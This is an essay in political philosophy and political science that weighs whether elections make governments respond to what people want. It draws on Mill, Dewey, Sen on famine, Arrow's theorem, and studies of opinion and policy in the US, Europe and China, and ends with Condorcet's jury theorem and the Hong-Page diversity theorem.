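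John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* that people can't rely on others to notice their interests, because each person is "the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests". He thought that the British Parliament of his day meant well by working people and was, if anything, too lavish in helping them, yet hardly any member ever looked at a question as a working man would. On strikes, almost every leading politician was certain that the employers were right and that the workers' case was absurd. Mill thought the workers' view was sometimes as near the truth as the employers', though he didn't claim it was usually nearer. If workers could make themselves heard in Parliament, he thought, politicians would have to argue the question much less superficially.

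Mill's argument that people are the only safe guardians of their own interests shows why they need some power to defend those interests, but it doesn't guarantee that one vote each will be enough. People can misjudge their own interests, as when they take up smoking, and a vote does little for a small group whose support no party needs.

John Dewey's remark about the shoe that pinches comes from *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), in which he answered the journalist Walter Lippmann. Lippmann thought ordinary citizens were too befuddled to direct public affairs and wanted to rely on responsible administrators. Festenstein explains in *Does Dewey have an "epistemic argument" for democracy?* that Dewey thought this plan would defeat itself, because experts who are cut off from public criticism stop learning what people need, and so "the wise cease to be wise".

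If Dewey was right, a ruler's judgement gets worse as he loses contact with the people he governs. Lippmann could answer that administrators can commission surveys and send out inspectors. But Popper's point about silenced complaints applies to surveys too, and the administrators would still have to care about what they hear.

### What votes leave out

In *Epistemología de la Democracia* (2022), a Spanish translation of her 2006 paper, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explains how votes, though crude, could help a government learn. She starts from Hayek's problem that knowledge is scattered among many people, who can share it through prices, votes or talk. Prices convey private preferences, but they can't establish which problems deserve public action. For example, religion doesn't become the state's business no matter how many people want their neighbours to share theirs.

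In her account, which draws on Dewey, votes and talk work together. By talk she means petitions, protests, newspaper investigations, opinion polls and public comments on proposed rules, most of which go on between elections. Officials learn from talk what is wrong and what a vote means, and votes give them a reason to take it seriously. She treats every law as an experiment, and complaints as the evidence that it has failed.

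One of her examples is Medicare Part D, which subsidises medicines for older Americans. Most people thought the main obstacle was a lack of money. Few foresaw that many private insurance plans, each with its own rules and forms, would confuse the people the programme was meant to help, or that nursing homes would face much more administrative work. The planners didn't have to be foolish or malicious to miss these problems, because they hadn't had to fill in the forms themselves.

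Anderson also thinks that dissent is useful after a decision. In a group that acts only by consensus, people who have given in are expected to keep quiet. Majority rule lets the losers go on objecting, and an organised opposition can remind everyone of what might go wrong. Anderson's approach treats people who keep disagreeing as a source of information. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* points out that we will tend to see them as simply mistaken if we think of an election as a search for one correct answer.

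Her main case, based on fieldwork by the economist Bina Agarwal, is about village groups that manage shared forests in India and Nepal. Unregulated use had badly damaged many of these forests, leaving little but twigs and monsoon grass. Five to seven years after the groups took charge, villages had flourishing forests, greater biodiversity and higher incomes. The programme would have looked very successful to anyone who measured only trees and money.

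The women who gathered firewood and fodder bore much of the hardship, and they had little say in the groups' decisions. About half the groups in Agarwal's survey banned gathering in the village forest altogether. In many villages, women who had spent one or two hours a day collecting firewood now needed four or five, and they took their daughters out of school to help. Some burned dung and dry leaves instead, which needed constant attention and filled their homes with smoke. Others walked to distant villages, where local people abused them as intruders.

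The women also knew things that would have helped the men who made the rules. They thought the forests could support far more gathering, especially if the villages planted more of the species that households use. They said the male guards were bad at catching rule-breakers because men who had never collected firewood didn't know where people would look for it.

Their complaints alone don't prove that they were right about the forests. Agarwal's later paper, *Gender and forest conservation* (2009), provides better evidence. It compared groups in both countries and found that forests improved more where women made up a larger share of the executive committee. Villages that give women seats may differ from others in ways that also help forests, but the result is what Anderson's argument predicts.

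Women in India and Nepal could already vote in national elections, but that did little to make a village committee listen to them. Giving the vote to most people therefore isn't enough by itself. People also need to be able to organise, and to speak where others make the decisions that affect them.

### Satisfied, or merely used to it?

Anderson thinks we should judge a law partly by its results and partly by whether the public accepts them. In *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth*, Michael Fuerstein (2019) finds a bolder idea in Dewey, who doubted that political questions already have answers for someone to discover. Most philosophers who defend democracy by the quality of its decisions assume that a right answer exists and that voters may be good at finding it. They call this tracking the truth, which is different from tracking what people want.

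On Fuerstein's reading of Dewey, a policy is right if a wide range of citizens would be satisfied with it after living under it, knowing the facts and thinking it over. People can be wrong about what will satisfy them, so finding the right policy is partly a matter of discovery. But their satisfaction is also part of what makes the policy right. Hayek described planners as lacking information that other people have. If Dewey, as Fuerstein reads him, is right, planners also lack information that nobody has yet, because people haven't had the experiences that will shape their judgement.

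Fuerstein's example is same-sex marriage in the United States. Americans opposed it by 60 percent to 31 in 2004 and supported it by 61 percent to 31 in 2019. He argues that the case for equality had hardly changed since the 1960s, but gay Americans had made their grievances public, won some rights, and lived more openly, so other people came to know them and sympathise. He thinks no panel of experts could have deduced this from principles, because it depended on how people would feel in a society that didn't exist yet.

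Same-sex marriage is a good example of the influence of talk and protest, but a less good one of the influence of elections. Judges took several of the decisive steps, including the Massachusetts ruling that led to the country's first legal same-sex marriages in 2004 and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision legalizing them nationwide. Meanwhile, voters in many states had approved bans. Fuerstein's account fits an open society in which elections are one part of how policy is made.

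A more serious difficulty is that people can become satisfied with bad treatment because they have adapted to it. The Indian economist Amartya Sen described a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a terrible famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did. The widows were no healthier than the men. Sen thought they had learned to expect so little that they didn't see their condition as a reason to complain. A government that relied on their answers would have concluded that few of them needed help.

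This makes Stockholm's change of opinion less impressive. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2009), in their study of the city's congestion charge, thought people had changed their minds because they could see that journeys were faster, but later research suggests otherwise. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014) studied Gothenburg, which introduced its own charge, and concluded that attitudes changed mainly because of status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever already exists, and not at all because the benefits were larger than people had expected. Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, reached a similar conclusion from data on four cities. Eliasson (2014), in *The role of attitude structures, direct experience and framing*, found that the people he surveyed seemed not to have noticed more than half of the shift in attitudes or about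 three-quarters of the fall in car trips.

If people tend to approve of whatever they have got used to, they will come to approve of a dictator's policies too, and their satisfaction afterwards tells us little about whether the policies were good. This is a weakness in Fuerstein's standard, although habituation has its limits. Support for the Swedish charges declined again after a later revision, according to a presentation published by the International Transport Forum, and Indian voters did not get used to forced sterilisation.

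Fuerstein's requirement that people be informed and reflective rules out satisfaction that rests on lies. But somebody has to decide when people are informed enough, and a ruler could dismiss every complaint by saying that his subjects would be content if they understood. The safest course is to give weight to satisfaction only where critics can speak freely and people can still go back to the old policy. Responsiveness depends on reversibility here because we can't learn much from people's approval of a policy they can't undo.

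Fuerstein sets aside the wider objections to Dewey's philosophy. He suggests that someone who rejects it could still value consulting people widely, since experts whose aim is people's happiness or personal autonomy also need to hear from them. This seems a sensible fallback, because it keeps the argument for listening to people without making their approval the measure of what is right.

### Why famine is a good test

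Famine is a good test of whether elections make governments respond to what people want. People want to eat, whether we judge by what they say, what they would endorse later, or what is good for them, and they don't get used to starving. Sen's claim that famines don't occur in functioning democracies is the best-known evidence that elections do make governments respond.

Sen's explanation starts with the causes of famine. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he examined the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed up to three million people under British rule. He estimated that Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5 percent below its average for the previous five years, but prices had risen far beyond what farm labourers and fishermen could pay. Other scholars think the shortage was larger. If Sen is even roughly right, though, a government can usually stop a famine quite cheaply by giving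 the poorest people work or food, provided it knows they are starving and wants to act.

In a democracy, newspapers and opposition politicians tell the government what is happening, and the next election gives it a reason to act. Bengal had neither in full during the famine of 1943. Censorship kept the worst of the news quiet until *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, published photographs of the dying that August. A government in London, which no Bengali could vote out, made the final decisions.

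China's Great Leap Forward shows what can happen when both are missing. From 1958, Mao Zedong's government forced peasants into giant communes and demanded huge increases in output. Local officials, afraid to report failure, claimed harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state based its share of the grain on those claims. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen writes that at the height of the famine the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. China even exported grain in 1959. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the programme that summer, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who might agree with him. Estimates of deaths from the famine range from about 15 million to 45 million.

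Sen quotes Mao as saying in 1962 that without democracy the leaders could not know what was happening below them. But Mao was talking about frank reports from party members, and had no intention of letting anyone vote him out. He recognized that leaders needed information, but overlooked that they also needed a motive to act on it, such as the risk of losing an election.

Independent India had severe droughts and widespread poverty but no famine on anything like this scale. When the rains failed in the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government, under pressure from protesters and opposition politicians, employed about five million people on public works at the peak of the crisis. Their wages let them buy food.

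This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of elections. India never tried anything like the Great Leap, so its democracy never had to stop a disaster of that size, although elections may be part of why it never tried. Elections also aren't the only protection against famine. British administrators in India, following written rules for famine relief, avoided a major famine from 1908 until 1943, and China has had no major famine since the early 1960s.

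The most damaging criticism concerns hunger that doesn't count as famine, and Sen has made it himself. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and the economist Jean Drèze compared India's death rate of 12 per thousand with China's 7 per thousand. In India's population of 781 million, that difference meant 3.9 million extra deaths a year. About every eight years, India's extra deaths equaled the toll of the Chinese famine, which by one estimate was about 30 million. India has improved since, but its National Family Health Survey of 2019–21 found that 35.5 percent of children under five were too short for their age, a sign of long-term undernourishment.

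A free press and regular elections didn't prevent this, probably because chronic hunger isn't news. Journalists photograph starving crowds and opposition politicians give speeches about them, but they don't do the same for a child who is a few centimetres too short, whose own parents may not know that anything is wrong. So elections and a free press work much better against harms that are sudden, visible and easy to blame on someone.

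Some cases may contradict Sen's claim. The Indian state of Bihar declared a famine in 1967, although people still argue about how many died. In Malawi, at least several hundred people died of hunger in 2002 under an elected government that had sold the national grain reserve. The worst case is Sudan, where a famine in the south killed perhaps 250,000 people in 1988, two years after competitive elections. Sen's defenders can reply that Sudan was in a civil war and that many southern districts hadn't been able to vote, which fits Mill's argument about people without a voice well. But if every famine under an elected government counts as proof that the democracy wasn't functioning, the claim becomes true by definition. It is safer to say that famine is much rarer where the people at risk can vote and newspapers can report on them.

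### When majorities go in circles

On most questions people disagree, and it may be unclear what "the people" want even if every person knows her own mind. Suppose three voters rank three plans for a congestion charge:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Charge, spend it on trains | Charge, spend it on roads | No charge |
| Björn | Charge, spend it on roads | No charge | Charge, spend it on trains |
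| Cecilia | No charge | Charge, spend it on trains | Charge, spend it on roads |

All three are being reasonable. Anna takes the train. Björn will pay for better roads but not for other people's trains. Cecilia would rather not pay, but if she must, she doesn't want more traffic near her house.

Anna and Cecilia prefer the train plan to the road plan, so trains beat roads by two votes to one. Anna and Björn prefer the road plan to no charge, so roads beat no charge. But Björn and Cecilia prefer no charge to the train plan, so no charge beats trains. The majority preference forms a circle, which political scientists call a Condorcet cycle.

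Whoever sets the order of voting can now choose the result. If the voters first decide between trains and roads, trains win and then lose to no charge. If they start with roads against no charge, roads win and then lose to trains. If they start with trains against no charge, they end up with roads.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a single consistent ranking for society, and he asked it to meet four conditions:

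- It works whatever rankings the voters have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Arrow showed that no rule can meet all four, so every rule can go wrong for some combination of preferences. He didn't show how often such combinations occur, and his result doesn't prove that democracy is impossible, though people sometimes take it that way. The problem doesn't arise with only two options. The result also assumes that voters can only rank options. If they could report how strongly they feel, other rules would become possible, but those rules would need a way to compare Anna's strong feelings with Björn's.

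The theorem does not support visionary rule either, because a well-meaning autocrat who wanted to combine his subjects' rankings into one plan would face the same difficulty. He could meet the other three conditions by following one person's ranking, presumably his own. That would give him the coherent plan that admirers of unelected rule hope for, but only by ignoring everyone else's ranking.

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued that election results have no clear meaning as the will of the people, which leaves a government with nothing to track. His reasons were that different voting methods can produce different winners from the same preferences, that politicians can manipulate the agenda or raise new issues to split a majority, and that we usually can't tell whether this has happened. He still supported elections because they allow voters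 to remove officials, a position close to Popper's.

Riker's fallback may not be secure. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986) that if election results are arbitrary, voters will remove officials arbitrarily too, and officials will have no more reason to fear them for governing badly. Riker can't dismiss votes as meaningless for choosing a programme and still rely on them to remove a president. His argument is stronger when voters choose between keeping the government and replacing it with one known rival, because a cycle needs at least three options.

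Gerry Mackie disputed the factual basis of Riker's argument in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He re-examined the historical cases that Riker and others had offered as real cycles, including disputes over slavery before the American Civil War, and argued that almost all rested on mistakes about what the people involved had wanted. He concluded that cycles are rare and do little harm when they occur.

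There is good reason to expect voting cycles to be rare. With three voters and three options, there are 216 combinations of strict rankings, and only 12 produce a cycle. If every ranking were equally likely, the chance of a cycle would be 5.6 percent, rising to about 9 percent in a very large electorate and higher still with more options. But real preferences aren't random. If the options run from left to right and each voter prefers whatever is closer to her own position, the middle voter's favorite option beats every other, and there is no cycle.

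The evidence mostly supports Mackie, though less completely than he suggests. Adrian Van Deemen's survey of published research, *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (2014), covered 265 elections and found cycles in 25, or 9.4 percent. That rate is probably too high for elections in general, because researchers are more likely to write about a cycle than about its absence.

Riker's point about voting methods holds even without cycles. In Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, the ballots showed that Nick Begich would have beaten either of his main rivals head to head. But he had the fewest first choices of the three, so he was eliminated and Mary Peltola won. The voters' preferences contained no cycle, yet a method that compared the candidates in pairs would have elected Begich.

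Elections that settle many questions at once cause another problem, named after the Russian political writer Moisei Ostrogorski. Imagine five voters, two parties and three equally important issues. Two voters agree with party X on everything. Each of the other three agrees with X on a different issue and with party Y on the remaining two. Y wins the election by three votes to two, although three of the five voters side with X on each issue. The winners could sincerely claim a mandate for their whole programme while a majority opposed each item in it. To find this out, they would need polls, protests or a separate vote on each question, like the one Stockholm held on its charge.

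## Do elected governments do what people want?

Opinion surveys show what people want on individual issues much more clearly than election results do, so researchers can compare those preferences with what governments then do. Most surveys measure people's current preferences, not what they would endorse later or what would be good for them.

### Agreement is not the same as influence

There are two common ways to measure the link between opinion and policy. One is congruence, the share of policies on which the government does what the majority wants. The other is responsiveness, which researchers estimate from place to place or over time by fitting an equation such as:

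policy = α + β × opinion + error

The economist John Matsusaka (2025) applies this equation to individual legislators, where β measures responsiveness. If legislators ignored what citizens wanted, β would be zero.

A government can do well on responsiveness and badly on congruence. Imagine ten states in which support for a law is 42, 46, 52, 55, 58, 61, 64, 68, 72 and 80 percent. Opponents have many ways to block it, so a state passes the law only if more than 65 percent want it. Only the three states with the most support have the law, so policy responds strongly to opinion. But in five of the other seven, a majority wants the law and doesn't have it. Policy therefore matches majority opinion in only half the states, which is what we'd expect from tossing a coin in each one.

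In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated opinion in each American state on 39 policies, including policies on abortion, health care and education. They found that state policy was highly responsive to opinion but agreed with the majority only about half the time. Matsusaka (2010) looked at ten prominent issues and found that state policy agreed with the majority 59 percent of the time, nine points better than chance. Matsusaka (2025) found that individual legislators voted with majority opinion 66 percent of the time.

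Policy could match public opinion 90 percent of the time without the government tracking what people want. If ministers took their orders from bankers, and the bankers agreed with the public on nine issues out of ten, the public would get its way on those nine without having any influence. To find out who has influence, researchers need cases where groups want different things, or where opinion changes before policy does.

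### Middle-income and affluent Americans

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Gilens and Page, is the best-known attempt to separate the influence of different groups. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For every question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the ninetieth percentile, whose incomes are higher than those of nine-tenths of the population. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side. Then they checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

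Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income Americans predicted policy when considered alone, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the views of affluent Americans and the positions of interest groups were added to the same statistical model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other two influences held neutral, a proposal had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or most middle-income Americans wanted it. Its chance rose from 18 to 45 percent when support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five.

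Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary Americans often get what they want, but mainly because richer Americans want it too. They called this "democracy by coincidence". If they are right, American policy comes close to failing the test for tracking what the average citizen wants. They were not reassured by the idea that the affluent might know better. Rich people may know a lot about tax law, they argued, but they have little reason to learn how food stamps or unemployment insurance affect the people who rely on them.

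Gilens and Page used people at the ninetieth income percentile to represent "economic elites", which meant a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They thought the truly wealthy probably had even more influence, but their data couldn't show this. They also couldn't test whether politicians act on what they expect voters to think later, which matters because the argument for democracy relies heavily on voters' judgement of results. They suspected this would seldom make much difference, since public preferences are fairly stable except around events such as recessions and disastrous wars.

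Critics have mostly used the same data. Bashir (2015) noted that middle-income and affluent Americans have very similar opinions, with a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. This makes it hard to tell which group is influencing policy. Bashir tested the method on simulated data in which he had set the influence of middle-income Americans himself. When their true coefficient was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated it as essentially zero in over 20 percent of trials. So the original study could easily have missed a substantial influence, although Bashir's simulation doesn't show that the influence exists.

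Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), simply counted how often each group got its way. Majorities of the middle and the rich (people at the ninetieth income percentile) agreed on 89.6 percent of the questions. Of the 185 questions on which they disagreed, the rich won 98 and the middle won 87, or 53 percent to 47.

The middle won nearly half the cases, 87 of 185, but it would have won about 98 if the government had ignored both groups and adopted the same share of proposals whoever wanted them. Most proposals fail, which gives an advantage to whoever opposes change, and the middle opposed change in 107 of the cases. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the rich wanted and 26 percent of those that only the middle wanted. Chance could just about explain that difference. The rich most likely had a modest advantage, worth about one extra win every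 two years.

The poor, at the tenth percentile, did worse. Branham and colleagues' figures show what happened to every proposal according to which groups had a majority in favour:

| Groups in favour | Proposals | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 23.8% |
| Poor only | 70 | 18.6% |
| Middle only | 24 | 37.5% |
| Rich only | 91 | 38.5% |
| Poor and middle | 54 | 20.4% |
| Poor and rich | 16 | 31.2% |
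| Middle and rich | 97 | 34.0% |
| All three | 881 | 40.0% |

Some of these categories contain few proposals, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, proposals that only the poor wanted did no better than proposals that no group wanted. When the poor and those in the middle wanted a change that the rich opposed, they got it about one time in five. The table also shows that much besides public opinion affects policy. The government adopted nearly a quarter of the proposals that majorities of all three groups opposed, and only 40 percent of those that all three supported.

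Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that a government that listened only to the affluent would still leave middle-income people fairly satisfied, even where the two groups differ. Suppose 72 percent of middle-income people want more money for schools and 52 percent want a higher minimum wage, compared with 60 and 40 percent of the rich. The rich support both policies less, but school funding is the more popular policy in both groups. If governments can only do a few things and start with the most popular, it doesn't matter much which group they consult. Enns found that the real data mostly follow this pattern.

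This may explain why middle-income Americans haven't revolted, but it doesn't show that government follows what they want. A government that followed the rich in Enns's example would refuse a higher minimum wage that most middle-income people wanted. And people who get what they want only because the rich want it too have no protection if the rich change their minds. Gilens and Page, and Enns too, acknowledged that politicians and powerful groups may have shaped what everyone else wants, which could explain some of the agreement between middle-income people and the rich.

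Enns also found that party divides Americans far more than income does. Middle-income and affluent people differed by more than 10 points on 18 percent of the questions, while strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by that much on 72 percent. Between 1999 and 2004, when Republicans held most of the power in Washington, policy followed the wishes of strong Republicans and had no clear relationship with those of strong Democrats. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks elections matter, because voters can change which party governs. But six years dominated by one party can't show what would have happened under the other, and a government that follows its strongest supporters may ignore everyone in between.

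If the replies to Gilens and Page are right, the poor are still in the weakest position. Enns and Wlezien, in *Who Gets Represented?* (2011), reported that income hardly affects opinion on crime or the environment, but that rich and poor differ by more than thirty points on welfare, where people in the middle are much closer to the rich. A government that followed the middle perfectly would therefore disappoint the poor on the issue that probably matters most to them. Majority rule would be working as intended, but the result would still harm them.

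There is only weak evidence that European governments treat rich and poor more equally than the American government does, even though American politics depends unusually heavily on private donations. *Not Just Money* (Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, 2021) found that German policy followed the preferences of better-off citizens much more than those of the poor. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (Mathisen and colleagues, 2024) found a bias towards the affluent in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The gap may be small in practice, however. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) compared policy with opinion across many countries and found only a slight bias towards the rich. These studies face Bashir's problem too, because rich and poor Europeans also agree about a lot.

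### Policy follows opinion slowly

A four-year limit may be too short to see a government respond. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw 2017) followed the American states from 1936 to 2014, measuring how liberal each state's public was on economic and social issues and how liberal its policies were. Where the public was more liberal, policy later moved in a liberal direction, especially on social issues. Because opinion came first, this is better evidence that policy follows opinion than agreement between the two at a single moment.

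Large shifts in policy came from small steps over many years. To use a made-up figure, suppose a state closes 5 percent of the remaining gap between policy and opinion each year. Closing half the gap would take more than 13 years, so a voter who wanted a change at 40 would be at least 53 before half of it arrived.

Caughey and Warshaw also found that a change of party explained only a fraction of the movement. Most of it seems to have come from officials already in office who adapted. They may have feared the next election, as Indira Gandhi may have done when the sterilisation campaign stopped before anyone had voted. But legislators also read the same newspapers and live through the same events as their neighbours, so they may have changed their minds along with everyone else. In that case, policy would have followed opinion even without elections.

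MIT News, describing the research, reported that states outside the South were more responsive to the public. Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s, which may help explain the gap in the earlier decades and suggests that elections matter, although the South differed in other ways too. Direct democracy and campaign finance regulation, which many people expect to help, seemed to make no clear difference to how well a state followed public opinion.

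### The public as a thermostat

Someone in a cold room asks for more heat, and stops asking once the room is warm. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) that public opinion works in the same way. Surveys usually ask whether the government should do more or less than it does now, so the answer depends on what it is already doing. In his model,

*R* = *P*\* − *P*

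where *P*\* is the level of policy that people want, *P* is the level they have, and *R* is how much more they ask for. If the government responds, *P* rises and *R* falls, although nobody's ideal has changed.

In 1980, for example, more than half of Americans said the country was spending too little on defence. The budget then grew quickly, and by the middle of the decade fewer than one in five still said so. Soroka and Wlezien found similar patterns in the United States, Britain and Canada in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010).

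In this model, a researcher who compared spending with demand for more spending year by year might conclude that the government was defying the public when it was following the public quite closely. Suppose that people want to spend 100 on defence and the government spends 80, so they ask for 20 more. If the government closes half the gap each year, spending rises to 90, 95 and 97.5 while the demand for more falls to 10, 5 and 2.5, so spending is highest when demand for more is lowest.

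If people kept asking for more whatever the government did, it couldn't learn from their demands when to stop. Voters can signal when to stop without knowing the budget, as long as they notice roughly which way policy has moved. But political scientists such as Achen and Bartels doubt that voters can turn what they notice into sensible judgements at the ballot box.

Thermostatic opinion also undercuts Curtis Yarvin's complaint that American democracy is too weak to do what majorities want on immigration. Gallup found that 28 percent of Americans wanted less immigration in 2020. Under President Biden, crossings at the southern border reached record levels, and the figure rose to 55 percent in 2024. Voters then elected Donald Trump, who cut crossings sharply, and by the middle of 2025 the figure had dropped to 30 percent. The majority that wanted less immigration got it within about a year,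 although other things changed in those years and many voters had different reasons for choosing Trump.

The evidence suggests that elected governments do what people want to a limited extent. Over decades, policy generally moves in the same direction as public opinion, and it can move much faster on an issue that decides elections. Over a few years, majority support is a poor predictor of whether a particular proposal will be adopted, especially when the majority wants something new. Middle-income people probably have some independent influence, though less than the affluent. There is little evidence that the poor have much influence when other income groups don't share their views.

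### Autocracies respond too

This helps the case for democracy only if elected governments respond to what people want more than other governments do. Unelected officials also answer letters and sometimes change unpopular policies.

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) tested this in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, a field experiment covering 2,103 Chinese counties. They posted requests on county government websites for help getting welfare payments for a family in hardship, and varied the wording at random. In some posts, the writer added that they might organise with others in the same position. In others, the writer threatened to complain to a higher level of government, and in others, the writer claimed to be a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party.

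About a third of the counties answered the plain request. Either threat raised the response rate by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, while Party loyalty made no clear difference. The threat to organise also made officials more likely to reply in public. Although county officials in China can't lose an election, unrest or complaints to their superiors can keep them from being promoted.

So officials can have a selfish reason to listen even without elections, which weakens any argument that unelected rulers must ignore the public. But answering a question about an existing welfare programme is much easier than changing the programme. A central government may want its county officials to be helpful while refusing to discuss its own decisions. Rory Truex's *Making Autocracy Work* (2016) found a similar pattern in China's national legislature, where members represent their constituents' views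 on many everyday matters but stay silent on questions that threaten the Party's hold on power.

The Chinese state also tries to prevent the pressure that works on its officials. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) studied which social media posts the censors removed, and found that people could often criticise the government, even harshly, but that censors deleted posts that might lead to collective action. Citizens can benefit when officials fear a protest, but may go to prison for organising one.

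China's largest recent policy reversal shows how far such responsiveness can go. For almost three years the government used lockdowns and mass testing to try to eliminate Covid-19. In late November 2022, people protested in several cities, and a few called for Xi Jinping, the country's leader, to resign. On 7 December the government abandoned most of the policy. The protests may only have hastened the reversal, since the government had begun to loosen the rules on 11 November, before the protests started, and the virus was already spreading out of control. Police detained some of the protesters. Xi kept his job, and the following March the legislature gave him a third term as president with no votes against him.

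## Do voters judge well enough, and would experts do better?

A government that follows public opinion will govern well only if the public's judgement is reasonably good. If most voters have little idea what they are doing, it may even be good that policy follows their views so loosely. Voters need less knowledge to notice that a government has failed than to choose the right policy in advance. But even at this easier task, voters in the earlier model had to be right about 83 percent of the time to do better than a stubborn visionary over twenty years.

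Plato's followers doubt that voters can check visionary rulers or make government reflect what people want. One reply is that a large electorate can be right even when each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

### A crowd of barely competent judges

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to people who vote sincerely between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance, *p*, of picking the correct one. If *p* is more than one half and the voters' errors are independent (one voter's error makes another's no more or less likely), the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows.

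Take three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time, because two voters can outvote a third who makes a mistake. For any odd number of voters *n*, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

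over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*.

| Number of voters | Chance of a correct majority if each voter is right 51% of the time | Chance if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 97.7% | 2.3% |

If each voter has a 51 percent chance of being right, a large electorate will usually choose correctly because luck evens out. Of 10,001 such voters, about 5,101 will be right on average, and that number typically varies by about 50 in either direction. The majority is wrong only if the number falls about 100 below that average.

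If each voter is right only 49 percent of the time, the same arithmetic makes the majority of a large electorate wrong almost every time, and a dictator who decided by coin toss would be right far more often. So the theorem doesn't show whether we should trust voters, only that majority voting magnifies whatever tendency they already have.

A large group of voters can be right more often than an expert, even if each voter is right less often. Suppose an expert is right 80 percent of the time and ordinary voters are right 55 percent of the time. A majority vote among the expert and two ordinary voters is right only about 70 percent of the time, which is worse than the expert alone. But a majority vote among 1,001 ordinary voters is right 99.9 percent of the time, as long as their errors are independent.

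### When everyone reads the same newspaper

Voters' errors are not independent. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, people who never meet may still rely on the same evidence and make the same mistake.

Suppose everyone reads one newspaper, which gets the facts right on 80 percent of questions. When it is right, each voter has a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly, and when it is wrong, each has a 40 percent chance. Over all questions, a voter is right 56 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), which would be enough for the jury theorem if voters made their mistakes independently. But a wrong story misleads everybody at once, and then the majority is almost certainly wrong too. The majority is right about 79 percent of the time with 101 voters and 80 percent with ten million,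 and adding more voters won't help. A single adviser with better sources, who was right 85 percent of the time, would do better than the majority.

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this result. They assume that the circumstances voters share help them at least as often as they mislead them. A bigger electorate is still better than a smaller one, but its chance of being right can't exceed the chance that those circumstances point to the right answer, plus half the chance that they point to neither answer.

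Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. It is hard to defend the theorem by defining independence more carefully. Voters' errors become independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences them all, such as a particular news story. But if that story is misleading, most voters are then more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the two assumptions.

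The limit also applies to committees of experts, because their members train at similar universities and read the same journals. Their limit may be higher than the public's, but adding similar experts won't raise it.

It's also unclear whether elections have correct answers at all. *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (Schwartzberg, 2015) holds that much of the work of democracy is arguing about aims, and that it's hard to say what a correct answer would be when one side wants less poverty and the other wants less welfare fraud.

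### Diversity and ability

The jury theorem does not account for any benefit from people knowing different things. Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that does, in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), which Page sums up as "diversity trumps ability."

An example from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows how it works. A problem has four possible solutions, and three people each take whatever solution they receive and improve it if they can:

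| Solution received | Its value | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns | Solver 3 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

Solver 1 is the best individual, with results that average 0.75 over the four starting points, compared with about 0.69 for each of the others. But if she starts from A, she gets stuck at B, as would any number of people who think exactly as she does. If she works with Solver 2, she turns A into B, he turns B into C, and she turns C into D.

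Hong and Page proved that a large enough random group of problem solvers will beat an equally large group of the best individuals under the following conditions. Everyone agrees how good each solution is, and nobody ever makes a solution worse. No solver can always reach the best solution alone, but someone in the pool can improve any solution that falls short of it. One solver is better on average than all the others, and there is an unlimited supply of identical copies of each.

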